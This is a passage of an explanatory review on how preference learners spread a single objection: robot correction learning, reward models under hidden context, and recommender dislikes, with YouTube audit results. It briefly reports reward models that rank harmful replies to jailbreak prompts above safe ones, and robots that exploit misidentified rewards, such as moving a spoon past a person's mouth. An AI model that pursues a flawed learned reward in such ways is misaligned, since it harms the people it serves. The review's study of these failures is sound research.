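β̂ estimates the β in the model of the noisily rational person, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, here the seven joints of the arm. Suppose the actual push has a squared effort of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared effort of 9, the person wasted little effort and β̂ is 7/(2 × 1), or 3.5. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared effort of 2, β̂ is 7/(2 × 8), or about 0.44, and the person was probably correcting something that the robot can't measure.

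The formula depends on the amount of wasted effort, not the proportion. A gentler push with a squared effort of 1, where 0.2 would have been enough, wastes the same share as the push in the second example but scores about 4.4, higher than the efficient push in the first example. A gentle push about a missing feature could therefore pass as relevant.

The robot next converts the score into a probability, using pushes from earlier trials in which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct. The update becomes

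new θ = old θ − αw(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where w lies between 0 and 1. It combines the probability that the push was relevant with how well the robot's features explain the new path. If they explain it equally well whether or not the push was relevant, w is simply the probability of relevance. Suppose a score of 3.5 makes a push 90 percent likely to be relevant and a score of 0.44 makes it 10 percent likely. A push that would have raised the weight on height by 0.4 then raises it by 0.36 in the first case and by 0.04 in the second. When w is 0, the robot ignores the push altogether.

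To test the score, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a physical robot arm as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterward, the researchers calculated the score as if the robot had known only some of the features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another. Relevant pushes scored significantly higher (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

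That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not large. It accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the scores, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis (F = 9.91, with 521 degrees of freedom). Irrelevant pushes mostly scored close to zero, while relevant ones varied widely, depending on how well the person pushed. A high score is therefore good evidence that the robot has the right feature, but a low one may only mean that the person pushed badly.

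Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study, also with 12 people, in which the robot learned as it went. The cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had a feature for the problem or lacked one. Each person worked with one robot that always made the full update and a second that made a smaller update when relevance was low. When the feature was missing, the second robot's path was significantly closer to the one the person wanted (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when the feature was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning from the second robot, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

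That last result makes sense, because a robot that discounts a push avoids learning the wrong lesson but doesn't learn the right one either. In the example of the person who felt crowded, the robot won't start staying close to the table, but it will undergeneralize and come just as close to the person tomorrow.

A larger set of features only partly solves the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to full demonstrations and pointed out that a richer hypothesis space makes a missing preference harder to detect. Some available preference will usually fit any single push fairly well, and the robot can mistake the remaining mismatch for noise. The robot needs many different corrections before it can tell that no single preference fits them all. In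 the extreme case, an assistant that allows any set of situations as a scope can fit every series of objections that doesn't contradict itself, so it never gets the warning that a poor fit would provide.

A low score also doesn't show what kind of feature is needed. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a place on a table where a vase stood on top of a laptop, and someone later moves the laptop. Should the robot now avoid the laptop, the vase, or the place? *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to find out from the next correction. When none of the robot's features explains a push near the laptop's new position, the robot shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be. It then checks whether one of those features would have explained the push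 there.

In their simulation, the shift made the value of a feature learned around the laptop fall from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the value of a feature learned around a vase elsewhere on the table stayed at zero. The robot inferred that the first feature belonged to the laptop and moved it to the new position. If no old feature had fitted, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one. Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated arm and report no study with participants. The method also assumes that each correction concerns one feature, but the experiments with real arms suggest that this is often untrue.

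### What the person could have done instead

The relevance score compares the actual push with a better one that the person supposedly could have made. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on such comparisons, since a choice reveals a preference only relative to the options the person turned down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

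The emoji case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user wanted a different emoji, but their device made it hard to insert one, so they just deleted the existing one. An assistant that assumes they could easily have replaced it will infer that they dislike emojis in general.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot in small grids where it had to reach a goal and, depending on a simulated person's true preferences, avoid lava. The person demonstrated the best route available to them. The robot then inferred the person's preferences from that route, but with a mistaken view of which routes had been available. The researchers measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the real options.

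The mistake usually caused no loss, and the median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed greatly. When the robot's set contained all the person's routes plus a better one that the person lacked, the average loss was 0.23. When the robot's set also left out some of the person's routes, the average loss rose to 2.06, and the worst single loss was 24.7. The worst inferences came when the person had only bad routes and picked the least bad. If the robot didn't know about the even worse route that the person had rejected, the chosen route could look like the worst one available. The robot then inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences, concluding that they wanted long routes with plenty of lava.

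Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err toward assuming too many options, since the most extreme losses occurred only when the robot's set left out some of the person's options. But assuming too many can also cause losses. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed the person could also have chosen a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and it lost 0.67.

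### Separating the person from the task

Some of a person's preferences apply to everything they do, while others apply only to the task at hand. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this distinction into the reward. In each task the person wants to maximize θ* + R, where R is the reward for that task and θ* stays the same across all tasks. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a particular space, while θ* includes courtesy to other drivers. A car that maximized only R could park in the right space but block another car in.

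One task is never enough to determine θ*, so the robot faces a series of tasks and acts on its best guess of θ* in each. If its behaviour is worse than optimal by more than a tolerance ε, that counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they wanted.

The algorithm keeps a region shaped like a stretched sphere that contains every possible value of θ*, and acts on the value at its centre. Each mistake shows that θ* lies on one side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm discards the other side and draws the smallest stretched sphere that encloses what is left. Since the region shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time and can't shrink below a certain size, the algorithm can make at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes with d features, a limit that grows roughly with the square of d. For a tolerance ε of 0.1, the limit is about 100 mistakes with 3 features and over 1,000 with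 10.

These limits hold even if an opponent picks the tasks to cause as many mistakes as possible, so ordinary use should produce fewer. But in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d for any algorithm. And if the tasks are all alike, the robot may stop making mistakes while knowing very little about how the person would want it to act in other kinds of tasks.

The most important assumption for the scope of objections is that the robot has R exactly right. Every mistake must then be due to the shared part, so the robot applies what it learns to all future tasks. Suppose a user deleted an emoji because the email carried bad news, and the assistant's description of the task left out the bad news. The algorithm would record the deletion as a lasting fact about the user. It might even eliminate the true θ*, and like Mitchell's version space, it cannot restore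 what it has eliminated. Amin and colleagues show how a robot can learn the shared part once someone has separated it from the task, but with a real objection, that separation is usually the difficult step.

### Inferring what is forbidden

Some shared preferences are closer to prohibitions than to weights. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) set out the problem of inferring such a constraint from demonstrations of different tasks, and gave a method that can guarantee that every case it marks as forbidden really is forbidden. When that guarantee holds, a robot using the method would not overgeneralize the prohibition, though it could miss part of it.

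*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) allows a more flexible set of constraints, which makes overgeneralization a serious risk. The method assumes that the reward for each task is known. When it finds behaviour that would have earned more than the expert's, it infers that the expert probably avoided that behaviour because it was forbidden. The algorithm alternates between finding the best behaviour under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that penalizes this behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's.

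When the method learns from only one task, it can easily forbid too much. If an expert crosses a room by one route, a constraint that forbids the rest of the floor fits the demonstration perfectly but makes almost any other task impossible. An assistant that watched a user write a single email could similarly conclude that everything missing from the email was unwelcome.

Demonstrations of other tasks narrow the prohibition, because whatever an expert does in any of them must be allowed. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts treated them as forbidden. The algorithm had to infer where the walls were from the routes that experts took to ten destinations. When it used routes to only one destination, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With routes to all ten,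 it approximately recovered the real walls.

The researchers also tried learning a separate constraint from each of the ten tasks, then averaging them or taking the highest value at each point. The results were still poor because each constraint contained its own false walls. Learning one constraint from all the tasks at once avoided this, since a wall that explained one expert's detour had to be consistent with the routes of the other nine.

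Even ten tasks can't reveal a prohibition in places that no expert had a reason to visit. Kim and colleagues show that recovering a constraint exactly would require optimal experts and about as many distinct demonstrations as there are combinations of situation and action. They also prove a more practical guarantee, that a constraint learned from enough tasks will work well on average for new tasks drawn from the same source. An assistant that has seen only a user's work emails would have no such guarantee for a birthday greeting, however many emails it had seen.

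## How does a reward model carry a judgement to new cases?

A reward model scores any answer to any request, so one rejected answer can affect replies to requests for which nobody compared answers. How widely it affects them depends on the reward model's features and the other comparisons in its training data.

### From a comparison to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability

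P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements more probable. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the winner's score is 3 higher than the loser's, the loss is about 0.05, and if it is 3 lower, the loss is about 3.05.

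This formula contains only the two scores, so it doesn't include why a draft won or where else that reason would apply. If the draft without the emoji wins in an email to the boss, the model can reduce the loss by lowering its score for emojis in those emails, in work messages or everywhere. If the winning draft is also shorter, the model can reduce the loss by favouring short emails.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward model as a language model with one extra layer. The language model turns the request and answer into a list of numbers, and the extra layer computes a weighted sum of them. This resembles the robots' cost functions, except that the network learns its own features.

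### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a reward model has just two features. One is 1 if a draft contains an emoji, and the other is 1 only if the emoji is in an email to the boss. Both weights start at 0, and the step size is 1. Each comparison then changes each weight by

(1 − p) × (feature in the winner − feature in the loser),

where p is the probability the model had given to the draft that won.

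A user now rejects an emoji in an email to the boss. The model had given each draft a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and both features are 0 in the preferred draft and 1 in the rejected one, so both weights fall to −0.5. The penalty for an emoji is now 1.0 in emails to the boss and 0.5 everywhere else, including birthday greetings.

Next, in a chat with a friend, the user prefers the draft with an emoji. The model had given this outcome a probability of 38 percent, so the general weight rises by 0.62, to about +0.12. The boss weight doesn't change, because that feature is 0 in both drafts. An emoji now gets a penalty of about 0.38 in messages to the boss and a small bonus everywhere else.

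| Comparisons so far | General weight | Boss weight | Emoji in an email to the boss | Emoji in any other message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against, boss | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| One against, boss; one in favour, friend | +0.12 | −0.50 | −0.38 | +0.12 |
| Ten against, boss | −1.51 | −1.51 | −3.02 | −1.51 |
| Ten against, boss; one in favour, friend | −0.69 | −1.51 | −2.21 | −0.69 |

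Repeating the same objection doesn't narrow its scope. After ten comparisons about the boss, the emoji penalty elsewhere is still half the penalty for the boss, because the two weights move together. A learner that used the size principle would have assigned more probability to the narrow scope after each comparison, while this one only penalizes emojis more heavily everywhere. It would then take three comparisons from chats with friends to turn the general weight positive.

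The features matter as much here as they did for the robot arms. If the model had only the general weight, the same two comparisons would leave it favouring an emoji in the next email to the boss. The source of the counterexample also matters, because the chat with a friend raises the score of emojis in a chat with a teammate too. That is a new mistake if the user dislikes emojis in all work messages.

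### When the labels leave out the context

In this example, the model's input at least included who would receive the message. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the deciding fact is missing. They call such facts hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison, what standard they applied, or the day of the week.

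They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives across all the hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose people compare three endings for a message, and the data don't record who the message is for. In 60 percent of the comparisons it is for a friend, and people like an emoji best, a plain ending second and a row of exclamation marks least. In the other 40 percent it is for a boss, and they like the plain ending best, the exclamation marks second and the emoji least.

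The emoji beats each of the other endings 60 percent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The plain ending beats the emoji 40 percent of the time and the exclamation marks every time, so its count is 0.7. The exclamation marks get 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks the plain ending first for everyone, although the emoji beat it in most comparisons. Without the exclamation marks in the data, the emoji would have won by 0.6 to 0.4, and the model would have ranked it first even for the boss.

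The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to provide less of this information, even though it is only a minor nuisance to those customers and is very valuable to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. That is unlikely for emojis, since the recipient probably affects the value of an emoji much more than that of a plain ending.

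To fix this, they have the model output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s. The probability that a beats b is then Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so more data won't necessarily remove it.

A test of this method used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied. The visible text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpful half and 77 percent on the harmless half, but only 53 percent on the combined data, so the method detected that information was missing.

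The researchers then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. For a model that output a range of scores for each reply, the figure was 13.4 percent when the researchers used a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

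Scoring by the bottom of the range in effect applies the strongest objections to everyone. This makes sense for dangerous instructions, but it could take emojis away from all users because a small minority hates them. The range shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view or when.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that separate ranges also lose information about which preferences occur together. Suppose half of all users dislike emojis and half dislike exclamation marks. A message with both annoys every user once if the two halves are different people, but it annoys half of all users twice if they are the same people. The ranges for emojis and exclamation marks are identical in both cases.

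Their method instead learns a set of complete reward functions, without needing to know who made which comparison. It goes through the comparisons one by one in random order, keeping only the candidate functions that agree with each. If no remaining candidate agrees, it skips that comparison. Different orders favour different groups' preferences, so repeating the process produces a varied set. They concede that a system would still have to work out which function suits a particular user, and that the lost connections matter less for a single chatbot reply than for a series of actions.

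### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when its input includes everything relevant. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 new ones, then trained a robot to maximize the network's scores.

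| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The networks scored this poor behaviour higher than the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward, so the robots were doing what the networks rewarded. In the feeding task, most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so bringing the spoon closer to the mouth usually also moved it towards the back of the head. The network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, and the robot sometimes carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

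The 1,770 test comparisons didn't expose the error because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. They included few near-scope cases, such as a spoon behind the head.

Removing features unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved the robot's behaviour. In a separate feeding experiment, leaving the food out of the reward model's inputs cut success from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

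A network doesn't necessarily learn a condition that it can represent. For example, whether a robot had scratched depended on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. The network had all the necessary measurements, but it didn't learn the combination even when the researchers added more comparisons or made the network larger. Performance improved sharply only when they added a feature for whether the robot had scratched.

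In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built simple grid worlds to study such mistakes. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in attempts where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward stopping anywhere. Their method picks the attempts whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty. In a version with lava, it raised the average reward from 8.70 to 17.65, but each average came from only five runs and the statistical evidence across tasks was weak.

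### Rules for the usual case, memory for the exceptions

Language reward models have the same problem. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and confident wording among their common shortcuts, and points out that many remedies work only on shortcuts researchers identified in advance. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined which judgements these models carry to new cases and which they merely memorize.

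They used two datasets with about 195,000 comparisons in total. For each dataset, they trained the same small language model 25 times on data from different groups of people, so that each comparison was included in 20 training runs and left out of five. If the model predicted a judgement well only after training on it, they counted the judgement as memorized.

In new comparisons, the models readily favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. When someone had preferred a shorter answer or a refusal, the models tended to memorize that judgement. In one dataset, the most heavily memorized comparisons included some where the preferred answer was a single word. The models overgeneralized the common preferences and undergeneralized the exceptions. A reward model could similarly memorize that an emoji was unwelcome in one email to the boss and still favour an emoji in the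 next.

The models also learned incidental details of the data collection, such as which of 21 chatbots had written an answer. These results are associations, and each comparison was left out of only five runs, which is few for estimating how well a model generalizes to it. But Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family.

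*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their judgement when the situation changes. Each of its 1,097 test items has four answers in different styles, and each answer comes with a request that it fits best. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suits a long, casual one. The four answers stay the same across requests, so a reward model can't do well by always favouring one style.

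The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 69.97 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best score for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. The model that did best on pairs ranked the four answers identically across three wordings of the same request only 57.95 percent of the time. Language models wrote the requests and answers, so the results might differ with real users. But the requests made the situation fairly explicit, and the reward models often failed to account for it.

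### Telling the model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the task in two. A system first works out the context and then judges the answers within it. Let Δ be how much better one answer really is than another, and let Δ̂ be the system's estimate. If c is the true context and ĉ is the one the system inferred, then

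|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the system would make even if it had the right context. The second is how far its estimate moves because it inferred the wrong context. Suppose the true value of leaving out the emoji in an email to the boss is 1.0. The system would estimate 0.8 if it had the right recipient, but it infers that the email is for a friend and estimates −0.4. The first term is 0.2 and the second is 1.2, so most of the error comes from misjudging the recipient. Mistaking the boss for a client would add no error if the system judged the emoji the same way for both.

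To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. A student in a nutrition class needs the first answer, while a student entering a business competition needs the second.

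Without the context, every model scored about 50 percent, as intended. An existing reward model scored 86.7 percent when the context stated what the answer should contain, but only 74.9 percent when the context described the student's situation and the model had to infer what mattered. Further training on similar examples raised these scores to 98.5 and 96.2 percent. On a dataset from other researchers, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.7 percent, a smaller but more informative gain.

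Models did not always use the context. An added instruction to favour bad answers should have made the reward model mostly disagree with the original human preferences. On one dataset, the existing model still agreed with those preferences 64.8 percent of the time, and after the extra training it agreed 51.8 percent of the time.

Inferring the context was harder than using it. The researchers wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. The trained reward model matched 52.8 percent of the labels without a profile and 80.3 percent with the true one. It matched 63.7 percent with a profile inferred from two comparisons and 76.2 percent with one inferred from 32. For one user, 32 comparisons raised the score only from 53.0 to 60.5 percent. These users were artificial and kept the same profile throughout, so a real user whose preferences depend on the recipient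 would probably need more comparisons.

Simply adding a user's history to the input can make a reward model less accurate. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized RewardBench*, which has 2,830 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair are of fairly similar general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best model reached 75.94 percent accuracy on one group of topics without information about the user, probably because many personal needs overlap with what most people want. Adding the user's past questions lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely requirements for the current question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

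Wang and colleagues found one reason why histories may help so little. They gave reward models a user's past comparisons, then reversed the labels so that rejected answers appeared as preferred ones. Of the predictions that had been correct, 85.95 percent stayed the same. Some should, since people with opposite tastes can still agree that an answer is bad, but this share is very high. In one case, including the histories raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44 to 97.06 percent, so the models did use them. They seem to have relied on clues such as what the user had asked about. An assistant with this fault might detect that emojis recur in a user's history but not that the user keeps deleting them.

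The proposed fix uses each of a user's past comparisons to adjust a small set of weights for that user. The adjustment raises the score of answers like the preferred one and lowers the score of answers like the rejected one, so swapping the preferred and rejected labels reverses the adjustment. The fix improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods.

### A set of weights for each person

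If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, a shared reward model has no good option. It can disappoint the 49 percent every time, or alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, where they propose a shared set of features and a separate set of weights for each person. Person h's score for answer y to request x is

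r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h,

where φ is the list of features and w_h is that person's weights. The model learns both from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

They tested the method on artificial users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70 percent of that user's other choices. Fitting individual weights to an ordinary reward model's features was no better than not adapting. An ordinary model averages people's judgements during training, so its features may leave out what people disagree about. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two much older language models, did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons as text. In a more realistic test, existing reward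 models stood in for users, and the method matched or beat the non-adaptive model in most cases.

The number of people who make the training comparisons also matters. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error. This limit shrinks as more people contribute, but it does not shrink to zero if the same few people make more comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

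Individual weights prevent one user's objection from changing everyone's results, but they don't determine which of that user's messages the objection applies to. The artificial users liked or disliked each property in every context, so the experiment didn't test conditional preferences. If nobody who made the training comparisons disliked emojis only in emails to the boss, the model may never have learned a feature for that combination. The features stay fixed, so a new user can't add one by making more comparisons.

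## How far does a recommender system spread a dislike?

Most recommender systems learn from their users' behaviour which items are similar. When a viewer rejects a cooking video, this learned similarity largely determines which other videos the system shows less often, unless the viewer has pressed a button that itself sets how widely the rejection applies.

### One dislike in matrix factorization

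Matrix factorization is a standard way to learn which items are alike. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are empty, because each user has seen only a tiny fraction of the items. The method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a cell, it multiplies the user's and item's vectors position by position and adds the results. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit the filled cells, and the same calculation then fills in the empty ones. Items end up with similar vectors if the same people tend to like them.

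Suppose a viewer's vector is (1, 0.5) and a cooking video's vector is (0.8, 0.6). The predicted score is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, so the system recommends the video. The viewer dislikes it, and the system treats that as a score of 0. The prediction was 1.1 too high. With a step size of 0.2, training subtracts 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 times the video's vector from the viewer's vector:

(1, 0.5) − 0.22 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.824, 0.368).

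The system now uses the new vector to score every video for this viewer, including videos the viewer has never seen.

| Video | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disliked video | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| A similar video | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| A video at right angles | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The opposite video | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.10 | −0.88 |

Each video's score changes by −0.22 times the dot product of its vector and the disliked video's vector. The effect therefore shrinks gradually as videos become less similar, reaches zero when their vectors are at right angles, and then reverses, so the opposite video's score rises. The similar video's score falls slightly more than the disliked video's (0.224 against 0.220) because its vector is a little longer.

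As with a reward model, the calculation leaves out the viewer's reason. If the viewer disliked a video because the presenter shouted, quiet cooking videos with the same audience still lose points, while a car-repair show with an equally loud presenter may lose none. Disliking the same video again would not narrow the range of videos affected.

Training usually moves the item's vector as well. In this example it becomes (0.8, 0.6) − 0.22 × (1, 0.5) = (0.58, 0.49). The video's score for a second viewer with the vector (0.5, 1) then drops from 1.0 to 0.78, although that viewer never objected to anything. With millions of ratings, one dislike moves an item's vector very little, but many dislikes can hide a video from people who would have enjoyed it.

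Newer recommenders compute the vectors with neural networks, but many still compare them in the same way. The news recommender in *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) builds two vectors for each reader, one from articles the reader stayed with and one from articles the reader closed within ten seconds. It scores a new article by how closely the article matches each vector. On logs from MSN News, adding the second vector raised the chance of ranking a clicked article above an unclicked one from 68.2 to 69.0 percent. Two vectors let the system store likes and dislikes separately, but similarity still determines how far a dislike spreads. A reader who closed an article because its headline was misleading may see fewer articles on the same subject.

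### Controls that fix the scope in advance

A platform can also set the scope of a dislike by rule. YouTube has separate buttons for rejecting a video and rejecting a channel, and muting a word on a platform covers everything that contains it. People can predict what such a rule will do, but it may cover more or less than they object to. Someone who blocks a channel over one series loses the channel's other series too, and still sees imitations of the first one elsewhere.

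Rules about topics are the hardest to write. When Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) sorted TikTok videos by topic for *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, they chose not to rely on hashtags because many videos have none and some uploaders use coded words to avoid suppression by the platform. TikTok lets users filter out keywords, but these filters would miss many of the same videos.

The participants Li and colleagues interviewed had few controls that were broader than a single post but narrower than the whole feed. Besides pressing "Not interested", they could report or block, which also applied to a single post or user, or turn off personalization altogether. Three participants turned it off, found the feed much less relevant, and turned it back on.

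Participants who wanted less of a topic therefore improvised. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One woman searched for something new to push out the posts that filled her feed. But the recommender generalized from her searches too. When she looked up exam centres, it also showed her posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which she didn't believe in and which made her anxious.

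### Mozilla's audit and YouTube's reply

Mozilla's 2022 study *Does this button work?* tested whether YouTube's controls worked. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos for every group except one. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a message, which differed by group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the viewer's history. In the fifth group with a button, pressing it did nothing.

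Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the same person had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated similarity for about 163 million pairs.

| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
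|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. But it measured them by assuming that a rejection covers all similar videos. Mozilla conceded that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterward might justify some of the similar recommendations. So the other 89 percent in the last row may not all be mistakes, since people may have been glad to see some of those videos.

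After watching a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, one viewer removed it from their YouTube history. YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories, and within about two months it recommended the same video again. The control failed even if the viewer objected only to that video. In YouTube's defence, removing a video from the history only withdraws evidence that the viewer was interested. It doesn't signal a dislike or ask YouTube to hide the video.

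In response, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez told the New York Times that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do* reports that the company also said Mozilla had misunderstood the tools, which stop a particular video or channel.

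By that standard, blocking a channel works even if similar videos then arrive from similar channels, as Gizmodo reported they often did. But YouTube's reply about what the buttons were meant to do isn't evidence of what viewers meant when they pressed them. The worry about echo chambers also gives a platform a reason to keep showing some videos on a topic even when it has correctly inferred that the viewer wants the whole topic gone.

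### What happens after many rejections

A later audit found a much larger effect from the button that had been least effective in Mozilla's experiment. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeated one action up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

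| Repeated action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% |
| Block the channel of a recommended video | −49% |
| Dislike a watched video | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% |
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% |

The two audits tested different behavior. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Those who rejected any videos rejected about five each. The automated accounts did nothing but repeatedly reject videos on one topic. Rejecting forty videos on the same topic from different channels is much better evidence of a dislike for that topic than rejecting one. Mozilla also counted recommendations in the sidebar beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues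 found no significant effect from any action.

After the accounts had blocked channels, videos on the topic still made up 16 to 24 percent of the homepage, and almost all of them came from channels the accounts had not blocked. After "Not interested", the share was between 0 and 10 percent, so that button also reduced recommendations from channels the accounts had never rejected. This is evidence against the claim that the controls stop only a video or a channel. However, each percentage comes from just 50 recommendations, so small differences between topics mean little.

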